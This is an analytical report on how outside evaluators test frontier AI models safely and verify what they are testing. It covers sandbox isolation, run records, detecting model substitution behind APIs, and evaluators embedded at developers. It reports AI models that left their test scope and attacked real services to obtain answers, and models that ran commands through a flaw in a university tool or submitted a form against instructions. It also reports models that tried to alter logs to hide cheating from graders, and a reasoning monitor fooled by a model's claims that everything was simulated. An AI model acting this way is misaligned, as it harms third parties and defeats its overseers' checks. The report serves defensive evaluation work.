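Earlier monitoring was too slow. Mythos 5's activity at AISI began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July through general security monitoring not designed for evaluations. Once alerted, its staff stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI traced its models' activity eleven days after they reached the internet. Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of transcripts afterwards, and found its cases months later. Only six of 141,006 runs were affected, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them.

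An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's tools flagged unusual activity from an ExploitGym run on 27 June, nearly two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. Under the company's new rules, responders are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also working on infrastructure that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

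A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tested several monitors on its past incidents, the live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a newer kind that reviews reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had repeatedly stated that everything was simulated. The evaluator should therefore add a simple rule that ends the run whenever traffic heads for an address that is not on the list, whatever the model says. Monitoring the reasoning requires access to the raw chain of thought, so a developer that makes such monitoring a condition has to supply it.

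### AISI's changes

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident and worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on new protections. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and revised how it designs the tests and their environments. This includes checking that each task is correctly specified and that the intended solution works.

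AISI and Anthropic arrived at much the same list after different mistakes, since AISI had opened the network deliberately and Anthropic had done so by accident. They differ mainly in who decides on exceptions. AISI staff must now justify internet access for a test, which used to be the default for cyber tests. Under Anthropic's practices, an outside evaluator that needs internet access for a pre-release model works with Anthropic to determine whether the two can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. Anthropic has good reason to insist on this, since its model would do the damage. But this also gives Anthropic a say in how outsiders test its models, and an evaluator might reasonably want the grounds for any refusal in writing.

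Anthropic's practices apply in full only to cyber evaluations, and that scope may be too narrow. In October the company reported further cases from other kinds of test, summarised in The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. One model ran into an error in a university's online science tool and used a flaw in the tool to run commands on the server. Another submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before submitting. The effects were minor, but nobody had asked either model to attack anything. Anthropic has since restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations and moved some of them offline.

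### Air-gapped or connected?

An air-gapped system has no connection to any outside network, so the model being tested must run inside it. An evaluator who reaches a closed model through an API cannot use an air gap, because every step of the test sends data to the developer's servers and back. In practice, most external evaluators choose between a sandbox that can reach only the API and one that can also reach some or all of the internet.

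The argument for giving the model internet access is that attackers use it to look up documentation, download tools and read about newly discovered flaws. AISI gave its agents internet access to match what a capable human attacker could do. If a dangerous model looks harmless because it was tested in a sealed sandbox, the developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak, and the resulting harm could far exceed that from any of the 2026 incidents.

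However, the people who bear the risk of a connected test have not agreed to take part in it. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros en parte* (2026), which relays a commentary on the incidents, makes this its main objection. A sealed network would also have removed most of the risk that materialised. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and the same is very likely true of AISI's, but not of OpenAI's, where the sandbox already had no direct connection. Sealing the network prevents accidents caused by an open connection, but the second barrier and the monitor are still needed for a model capable of finding a new flaw in the network's isolation.

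Evaluators can also recover much of the lost realism offline by stocking the sandbox with tools, manuals and a copy of a package library, and by building imitation websites for the agent to use. AISI's agents needed the internet only for downloads, so a well-stocked sandbox would have worked nearly as well. These copies and imitations take work to build, and the copies go out of date. Live services and people are harder to imitate, but it would be indefensible to measure how well a model deceives strangers by letting it deceive real ones.

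A network connection can also make a test less informative. OpenAI's models went to Hugging Face for the answers. When a model finds a solution online, it shows that it can search or steal, but the evaluator learns little about whether it could discover a software flaw by itself.

The proposal in Diario TI would start tests on simulated networks with imitation services, then move them to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. Tests would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with listed destinations and human approval. This seems right, and simulated networks should be enough for most tests of hacking ability, where the targets are simulated anyway. Internet access is easier to justify when the live internet is the subject, as in a test of how well an agent researches current events. Even then, the agent rarely needs to create accounts, post anything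 or log in, and the evaluator can block all three.

An evaluator who suspects that isolation is lowering the model's scores can run the same tasks in a sealed sandbox and in one with access to a few approved sources of documentation. If the scores hardly differ, there is no case for opening the network further.

### Setup errors also distort the score

The same faults that let a model escape can also make its test results wrong. For example, a model might be meant to enter a simulated company network with an ordinary employee's login, but a setup error leaves an administrator's password on the first machine. The model then takes over the whole network in every run.

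Starting with more access than intended left the model with less to do, so its perfect record overstates what it would achieve from the intended starting point. It is hard to say by how much without repeating the runs. The error can also spoil a comparison with an earlier model. The gap between the two models stands if the earlier one had the same password within reach and still failed, but otherwise some of the gap could come from the error.

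Other errors lower scores. AISI found that in some of its 122 runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going out of scope. An agent that stopped there, as it should, would have failed a task it might have solved. If all 198 of ExploitGym's unsolved tasks are impossible, no model can score above 78%. A model that solves 630 tasks would then score 70%, even though it solved 90% of the possible tasks. If an agent spends a run attacking a real company because the intended target is unreachable, the run counts as a failure, even though the agent may have shown considerable skill.

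### A record of every configuration

Evaluators often discover such errors long after the test and then have to work out which runs were affected. This proved difficult in 2026. Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of transcripts from environments with internet access, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. With a reliable list of the runs that had an open network, Anthropic could have done much of this work with a database query.

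The SC Media commentary argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt", an idea borrowed from how software companies manage changes to live systems. When something goes wrong six months after a change, engineers want to know which version ran, with which configuration, who approved it and what has changed since. Given the failures of 2026, a record for each evaluation run might include the following.

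| What to record | What it lets the evaluator find later |
|---|---|
| Time of the run, model version, and which safeguards were off | Runs of a particular model during a particular period |
| Versions of the harness, sandbox image and supporting services | Runs that used software later found to be faulty |
| Network rules in force, and the result of the connection test before the run | Runs that could reach the internet |
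| The exact prompt, including its statement of scope | Runs in which the prompt gave the model false information |
| Accounts, keys and privileges that the model had at the start | Runs with too much or too little starting access |
| Result of the solvability check | Failures caused by a broken task |
| Alerts, interruptions, changes during the run, and who approved them | Runs that someone altered or should have stopped |

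Suppose an evaluator learns in September that one sandbox image had an open connection from March to May. It searches its records and finds that 60 of one customer's 400 runs used that image during those months. It can warn the customer the same day, examine the transcripts of those 60 runs first, report a corrected score from the other 340, and repeat the 60.

This works only if the record contains measurements. Irregular's plans and Anthropic's prompt both described an environment without internet access, so a record copied from either would have listed every affected run as safe. A connection attempt from inside the sandbox just before each run would have shown that the internet was reachable.

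The evaluator should also log the agent's activity from outside the sandbox and store the logs where the agent cannot reach them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automatic grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors relied on.

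## How does a remote evaluator know which model is answering?

The record of an evaluation run should name the model version. In the most common arrangement, however, the model runs on the developer's servers, so the evaluator cannot observe which version is answering and can only record the version name the API returns. Whoever controls the servers can serve a different model under that name.

### What the API hides

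The evaluator sees only the answers. The server may have loaded the wrong weights or a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. Filters, a hidden system prompt or special treatment of the evaluator's account can also change the answers without the evaluator noticing.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists many more settings that can change while the weights stay the same, including the tools and search sources a model can use, its memory, and the rules that send each request to one of several models. These rules may apply only to some users or at some times of day. An evaluator can therefore test the right weights and still learn little about the product that customers use.

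When the tested system differs from the released one, the direction of the error depends on the test. A weaker model makes the results of a dangerous-capability test look reassuring, and a hidden instruction to behave well does the same for a propensity test. On a public leaderboard, a developer gains from entering a better model than the one it releases.

### Faults without deceit

Many problems are probably accidental. Brundage and colleagues report that providers silently swap in quantised or weaker models when their servers are overloaded, and update models mid-evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results. Some API bugs appear only after hours of testing, and very large models are prone to timeouts. A new reasoning setting can also break an assumption in the harness.

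Any of these can distort a score as much as deceit, but they should leave a different pattern. Overload also affects other customers and varies with traffic, while special treatment is tied to the evaluator's account. If the model is already on sale, the evaluator can send the same harmless prompts from its own account and an ordinary customer's, then compare the answers.

For an unreleased model, the evaluator can at least check whether the model changes during the test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with "border inputs", prompts for which two or more next words are tied as the model's most likely choice. A small change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the words appears far more often than before. The method needs no access to weights or log-probabilities and costs about a thirtieth as much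 as existing ones. It would not reveal that the evaluator had been given the wrong model from the start.

### When the tested version is not the released one

In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. Meta had entered a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". When the official version came out, users noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard entry, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

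LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, 2025). The site released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and changed its rules. In Meta's defence, the name included the word "experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But Arena, as the site now calls itself, writes that its policy has always been to publish results only for publicly available models. Meta did not plainly lie, but it disclosed too little for voters to know what they were ranking.

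Safety evaluators face a milder form of the same problem because they often test a checkpoint, a saved state of a model still in training. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, according to which Apollo Research received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Anthropic disclosed this, but a finding about an early checkpoint applies to the released model only if later training did not change the relevant behaviour. Evaluators should therefore repeat at least a sample of their tests on the final version.

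### What a score can reveal

Suppose a model's true score on a certain kind of question is 60%, but the developer's system sends 30% of the calls to a cheaper model that scores 40%, without telling the evaluator. The expected score is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. With 400 questions, the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 400), or about 2.5 percentage points.

If the evaluator knows independently that the real model scores 60%, a result of 54% is strong evidence that something is wrong, because the real model would score that low less than 1% of the time. Without that knowledge, 54% looks like an ordinary result from a model whose true score is 54%.

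The source of the 60% figure therefore matters. If it comes from the developer, a different harness or prompt could explain the gap. If the evaluator measured it earlier on another 400 questions, that measurement has its own error, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of six points or more in either direction about 9% of the time. If the same mixture of models also answered the earlier questions, both scores will be near 54% and the evaluator won't see a gap.

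Smaller substitutions are much harder to find this way. If the cheaper model answers only 10% of calls, the expected score is 58%. That gap is a third as large, so the evaluator needs nine times as many questions, 3,600, to detect it as reliably.

### Comparing the text itself

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether answers from an API could have come from the same model as answers from a trusted reference, such as weights that Meta has published. The evaluator collects both sets of answers using the same prompts and settings. The test compares the words in the answers, because marking an answer right or wrong discards most of the information in it.

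An evaluator can test whether an API is serving the expected model by comparing its answers with reference answers from that model. One measure counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or word fragment). If A is the average count for two reference answers, B for two API answers, and C for one of each, the discrepancy is A + B − 2C. For example, if A and B are both 20 positions out of 50 and C is 17, the discrepancy is 6. To check whether chance could explain that, a computer repeatedly shuffles the labels "reference" and "API" among the answers and recalculates the discrepancy. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a discrepancy of 6 or more, the evaluator concludes that the two sources differ.

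In simulations with an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected an altered model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). Gao and colleagues then tried it in the summer of 2024 on 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and it flagged 11. A flag does not prove dishonesty, because quantisation, a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting can also change the text.

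*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines providers who try to avoid detection. Asking a model what it is doesn't work, because a system prompt can tell it to give another name, and models asked about their size or quantisation answered correctly less than 5% of the time. Classifiers trained to tell a quantised model's writing from the original's did no better than chance. Even Gao and colleagues' test detected quantisation in smaller models less than 20% of the time, far below the median in the original simulations. Log-probabilities give stronger evidence, but some APIs don't return them.

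A provider can also use the cheaper model for only a fraction of requests, or recognise benchmark questions and send those to the real one.

### The newest tests

Honest providers run the same model with different temperatures (how much randomness goes into each word), repetition penalties and default system prompts, so a test that allows for only one setup will raise false alarms. To avoid this, *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) has the auditor run its own copy of the claimed model and calculate how improbable each API answer is under it. The auditor then finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch, which accounts for much of the honest variation. Finally, it counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable, and flags the service if there are more of them than honest setups produce. In one experiment, that limit was seven answers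 out of 200.

On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The table shows how often the test detected substitution with 200 requests.

| Substitute and claimed model | 5% of requests replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for Qwen3.8-27B, short answers | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B for Gemma-4-31B-it, short answers | 29% | 89% | 100% |
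| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider for Qwen3.8-27B, short answers | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform for Qwen3.8-27B, long answers | 0% | 0% | 7% |

A model from another family is easy to detect, but the previous release of the same model can be almost undetectable. Versions heavily quantised to four bits per weight also went undetected when the answers were short. These results are still a large improvement on two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues. When Mei and colleagues adapted those tests to the same conditions, neither detected any substitution at 10%.

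*CertClaim* (2026) tests coding agents. With one batch of tasks, it detected between 88% and 100% of services that sent half of their traffic to a cheaper model, and with four batches it detected all of them. But part of the method relies on simple one-off requests that a provider can recognise and answer with the real model. When the provider did that, detection fell as low as 15% for a four-bit copy and 10% for modified models that behaved almost like the original.

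Researchers try to make their tests look like normal use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) calls for prompts that providers cannot distinguish from ordinary traffic. This helps a customer checking a reseller but helps an external evaluator much less, because the developer can recognise the evaluator's account whatever the prompts look like.

### The missing reference

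API-TAIL needs the weights of the claimed model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) does not, but it assumes a trusted endpoint, meaning a service known to run the claimed model. For an unreleased closed model, the evaluator has neither, because only the developer holds the weights and the developer would also control any reference endpoint. Matching answers from two endpoints controlled by the same company show only that the endpoints are consistent with each other.

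The evaluator gets a better reference for comparison once the model is on sale. During the evaluation, it can save the model's answers to a few dozen harmless prompts. It can later send the same prompts from a customer account that the developer doesn't associate with it, and compare the answers. Brundage and colleagues recommend statistical signatures of this kind to confirm that the audited model is the deployed one. This check is only possible after release, but a developer that expects it has less reason to submit a special version for evaluation.

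If the answers differ between the two rounds, the evaluator has to find out why. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) points out that an outside test cannot distinguish a different model from an added search tool or some other change in how the service runs. The evaluator should therefore request the same system prompt and settings in both rounds, and ask the developer about any remaining difference.

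A match also does not prove that the evaluator is reaching the expected model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, found models whose answers differed statistically from the official ones. It warns, however, that passing such a test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers. A model could write ordinary text exactly as before and behave differently when asked about weapons.

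Most of these methods were also designed to catch companies saving money. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* excludes changes in reasoning effort because they bring a reseller no extra profit. Lower reasoning effort could make a dangerous model look harmless in a safety evaluation, so evaluators should test for it.

Substitution tests are useful for finding accidental substitutions and changes over time, and they take few enough resources to run in every evaluation. They offer little protection against a developer set on deceiving an evaluator about an unreleased model. Detecting that kind of deception would take evidence from the computation itself, such as attestation of the loaded model or rerunning some of the calculations.

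### The prompts reveal the test

A developer that receives the evaluator's questions could train on them, have staff write good answers to them, or build a filter that recognises them next time. The evaluator can keep the answer key private unless it uses the same developer's model to grade the answers, which means sending the developer the key too.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how unclear such arrangements can be. OpenAI commissioned the 300 core problems from the research organisation Epoch AI and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it receives only the problems. Many contributing mathematicians had not known of OpenAI's role, which Epoch AI needed the company's permission to disclose. In a comment under the post *FrontierMath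 was funded by OpenAI*, an Epoch AI staff member wrote that a "verbal agreement" prevented OpenAI from training on the material.

Neither statement suggests that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders have no direct way to check. Such a promise should be in writing and also cover using the problems to choose between model versions, which can inflate a score without any training on them.

The 50 held-back solutions allow a partial check. If OpenAI's models did much better on the other 250 problems than on equally hard problems whose solutions were held back, that would suggest the models had benefited from the solutions. But with scores around 50%, the difference would have to be about 15 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Holding back solutions is also weaker than holding back questions, since a developer that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them.

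Errors in a secret test are also harder to find, because outsiders cannot check questions they have never seen. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, nearly all of which are private. An evaluator with a secret test therefore needs to pay independent experts to check it.

Evaluators should treat any question they send through the API as exposed. To reuse a test, they can send some questions now and keep others of similar difficulty for a later model. Checks on the model's identity send the same prompts repeatedly, so those prompts should have no value as test questions. Gao and colleagues, for example, used snippets of Wikipedia.

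Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's questions and the model's answers without consent. They report that companies often decline to guarantee even that they won't train on this data. They also suggest adding canary data, which is distinctive text that should appear nowhere else. If a later model can reproduce the canary, it was probably trained on the test. But a developer can remove the canary before training, and evaluators can't use it to detect whether an employee has read the questions.

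A developer that honors a promise of zero data retention can still scan prompts on arrival, because the promise covers only storage. Deleting the prompts also destroys evidence that both sides may need after an incident. It would be better for the developer to delete the text but keep a log of the model version, settings and filters used for each request. The evaluator keeps its own transcripts, which together with the log would show what happened.

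### What a written assurance is worth

Because evaluators can verify little through an API, they ask developers to put facts in writing. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Lucas Sato of METR has acknowledged that the published report left out some details, including the exact wording, so the public could not judge it. Sato added that no redaction had affected METR's conclusions.

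Later that year, METR published a summary of OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, and that it had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically. METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements and assumed they were true. Disclosing this is the right way to report such assurances, because readers can see which conclusions depend on the company's word.

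For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it tested both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. OpenAI also updated its answers to an earlier questionnaire. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions because of OpenAI's review.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 depended on the claim that each company had supplied its most capable model. Even a perfect identity test couldn't confirm this, because it would show only which model was answering, not whether the company had a stronger one. METR writes that companies could also leave the project without public notice at any time before they approved the release of their non-public information, so a company that disliked the findings could have withdrawn without readers knowing. METR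 did keep the right to publish the overall report without the companies' approval, and it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose.

Written assurances make it harder for a company to pass off a lie as a misunderstanding, though they cannot stop it from lying. They can also prevent honest mistakes, because someone at the company has to look up the answer before signing. To be useful, an assurance should identify the checkpoint and its level of quantisation, describe the system prompt, filters and reasoning settings, and state whether the evaluator's account receives any special treatment. It should also require the developer to report changes during the test and to say whether it uses a more capable model internally.

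If a developer refuses to confirm one of these points, the evaluator should report the refusal. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide.

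## Can an evaluator trust a laptop, workspace and network supplied by the developer?

Evaluators who work inside a developer can examine things that remote evaluators must rely on the company to describe, such as how it monitors its own agents. But they often use the company's laptops and network, so the company under review also runs the equipment that collects the evidence. This equipment protects the developer's secrets well, but it doesn't keep the evaluator's thinking private, and evaluators can't use it alone to confirm that the evidence is complete.

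### How developers have equipped embedded evaluators

METR took part in three embedded engagements in the spring and summer of 2026, each on different terms.

In March, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available for questions and feedback throughout, according to METR (2026). METR sent Anthropic a 26-page report, gave some of Rein's colleagues only a redacted version, and published a post about the exercise.

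Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. OpenAI first offered them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers too. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out. In August they published a detailed report, which OpenAI had the right to redact.

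METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August for a pilot review of the company's monitoring system. They could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. Both used OpenAI-issued devices that "never left the premises", according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, citing CNBC. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

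The reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI both found new vulnerabilities in the monitoring systems, and the companies say they have patched at least some of them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic would also give them desks, access badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, which draws on the Associated Press.

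The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as wanting outsiders to check Anthropic's practices at the level of "nuts and bolts". Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he says in Ball's (2026) *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. The same concern applies to a company laptop, where evaluators can read far more than in a published report but the company's administrators still decide what it can open.

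By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware and office space. Reuters reported that Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds the model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share it when the stakes justify doing so.

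Clubic also reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. This limits leaks, but it leaves fewer knowledgeable colleagues to catch the team's mistakes. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes writing embedded evaluators into legislation, so the terms of this early arrangement may become a model for others.

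OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. OpenAI promises them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

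None of the four can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

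### What company equipment does to each guarantee

A managed laptop keeps the developer's secrets on site because the developer can block copying and the laptop never has to leave the building.

The evaluator's secrets are much less safe, because a company's administrators can usually read whatever is on the laptops they manage. Notes can reveal more than actions. In the March review, Rein played an AI agent trying to get past Anthropic's monitors. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered Rein's notes and brainstorming. A developer that read an evaluator's notes would likewise know which weakness the evaluator suspected before the evaluator had tested it.

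Using the developer's network makes less difference to containment. The developer already monitors that network, which helps if an agent misbehaves during a test. But an agent that the evaluators run there also starts closer to the developer's code and weights than it would on an outside network.

Integrity of the evidence is harder to judge, because a host that wanted to interfere could do so in several ways.

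| What the host could do | How easy it would be | Whether the evaluator would notice | Cost to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read notes and messages | Easy: ordinary management software often allows it | Rarely | Low, unless an employee reveals it |
| See which records the evaluator opens | Very easy: security logs already show it | No | Almost nothing |
| Leave out records | Easy in one database, harder in several that should agree | Perhaps, if another system still lists them | Administrators would know, and discovery would discredit the company |
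| Rewrite records | Hard: backups and related records have to match | Often, with an independent copy | Deliberate forgery, with possible legal consequences |
| Alter the search or analysis tools | Hard: the change has to work for searches nobody can predict | Sometimes, by repeating a search with another tool | Skilled engineers' time, and more people who might talk |

No public report shows that a developer has done any of this to influence an external evaluator's findings. The table describes what control of the equipment would allow a developer to do.

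A developer that hosts the evaluator's workspace can learn what interests the evaluator without meaning to, because a sensible security team logs who opens which file. Suppose an evaluator opens 40 records about one failed alarm on a Monday. If the team responsible for the alarm finds out, it can have an explanation ready by Wednesday, and a manager can brief the people the evaluator is about to interview. The evaluator then hears a rehearsed account, even though every record is genuine.

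Fear of surveillance can also do harm even when nobody is watching, because an employee who fears it is unlikely to contact an evaluator over the company's network. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva. There is no finding that anyone searched a phone.

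### Whose laptop should it be?

The best reason to accept company devices is that evaluators would probably see much less without them. A developer has less reason to withhold files if it knows they cannot leave the building, and some internal tools may run only on company-managed machines. Leaving personal devices at the door is also ordinary practice at sites that handle secrets.

An evaluator's own systems are not automatically safer than those a developer supplies. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole one of its API keys for public models and later systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an organisation that kept several developers' secrets on its own laptops would be a very attractive target.

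Evaluators have equally good reasons to want their own devices. They need to discuss among themselves whether a finding is serious, whether a manager's explanation is believable, and whether to challenge a redaction. If they do this on the developer's laptops, the developer can read the discussion. On their own devices, they can also run tools the developer did not choose and keep a record it cannot edit. A developer that ends an engagement early can take back its laptops with all the evaluators' notes on them.

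The developer's argument mainly concerns its own code and documents, while the evaluator's mainly concerns its own reasoning. This suggests using two devices, with the developer's laptop for reading the developer's material and the evaluator's for recording its analysis. But good notes contain both kinds of information. For example, "the monitor skips this type of traffic" is the evaluator's conclusion, and it also reveals confidential information about the developer's system.

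A computer that belongs to the evaluator but never leaves the site would largely meet both demands. It would have no network connection and an encrypted disk to which only the evaluator holds the key. This would assure the developer that nothing had left the building, and the evaluator that only its colleagues had read what was on the disk. At the end, a lawyer acceptable to both sides could check the notes before the evaluator took them away. Because the developer would have the machine overnight, the evaluator would need a locked cabinet and some way to detect tampering. But the equipment is cheap, and a developer would find it hard to justify refusing even this arrangement on security grounds alone.

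### Why inspecting the tools is not enough

An evaluator might accept the company's laptop and try to inspect its software before using it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why this can fail in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, which the machine runs. Compilers are programs too, and often translate their own source code, and Thompson showed how an attacker could exploit this.

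1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever the compiler translates the program that checks login passwords, it adds a secret password. The login program's source code looks clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can find the change.
2. The attacker adds another change, so that whenever the compiler translates its own source code, it puts both changes into the result.
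3. The attacker translates this altered source code once, installs the resulting binary, and then removes both changes from the source code.

The compiler and the login program now both have clean source code. But the installed compiler still adds the secret password to the login program and passes both changes on to every new version of itself. Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people who use untrusted tools to translate and run it. The same kind of attack could also be hidden at a lower level, for instance in the instructions built into the processor.

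The log viewer on an evaluator's laptop could leave out certain entries even if the developer handed over the viewer's source code and that code was flawless. The compiler could have been altered or, much more simply, somebody could have installed a different program.

The computer scientist David Wheeler published a partial answer, *diverse double-compiling*, in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 doctoral thesis. The technique uses an unrelated compiler (T) to check whether a suspect compiler's binary (A) matches its source code (S).

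1. Translate S with A, and check that the result is identical to A. This shows that the process is repeatable. An altered compiler would pass too, because it reproduces itself.
2. Translate S with T. Call the result B. It will differ from A bit by bit, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave as S prescribes.
3. Translate S with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

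If compiler A is honest, A and B are both compiled versions of the source code S, so they must produce the same output when they compile S. A's output is A itself and B's output is C, so C is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's trick, it inserts the trick into its output. B doesn't, because compiler T built it from clean source code, so C is clean and differs from A.

The comparison works only if the compiler gives exactly the same output each time. T may have faults, as long as it translates S correctly and doesn't contain the same trick. Someone must also read S, because a match shows only that the binary corresponds to S, and S could contain something malicious. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and used it to detect an attack deliberately planted in a Lisp compiler.

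An evaluator would have to run the comparison on its own machine, because an altered laptop could report a false match. The method also doesn't check the laptop's operating system and hardware, or the server that sends it data. A developer that wanted to hide a record would hardly need Thompson's trick, because it could keep the record off the server. Even an unaltered log viewer would then display an incomplete log. Evaluators should therefore spend more effort checking the data than the laptop.

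### Checks that do not depend on the laptop

The easiest protection is for evaluators to hold their discussions off the premises and keep their hypotheses and draft conclusions off the host's network. The developer can keep its security logs, but the contract should let only a small security team read them and forbid that team from telling the people under review what the evaluator has opened. The evaluator cannot verify that the team complies, but under this rule even a casual remark to those people would be a breach of contract.

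Evaluators should also choose which records to examine. A random sample is little use if the developer has already removed embarrassing records, so the evaluator first needs a list of every record that should exist. This list should preferably come from a system kept for another purpose, such as billing teams for computing time. If that system lists 10,000 agent runs and the log database holds 9,950 transcripts, a computer can identify the 50 runs without transcripts in seconds.

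Altered transcripts are harder to find, since each has to be compared with another copy, such as a backup. Suppose somebody has rewritten 50 of the 10,000. An evaluator who checks 200 at random has about a 64% chance of including at least one altered transcript, and one who checks 600 has a more than 95% chance. The evaluator should name the chosen transcripts only when the developer can produce the backups at once, so that nobody has time to edit them.

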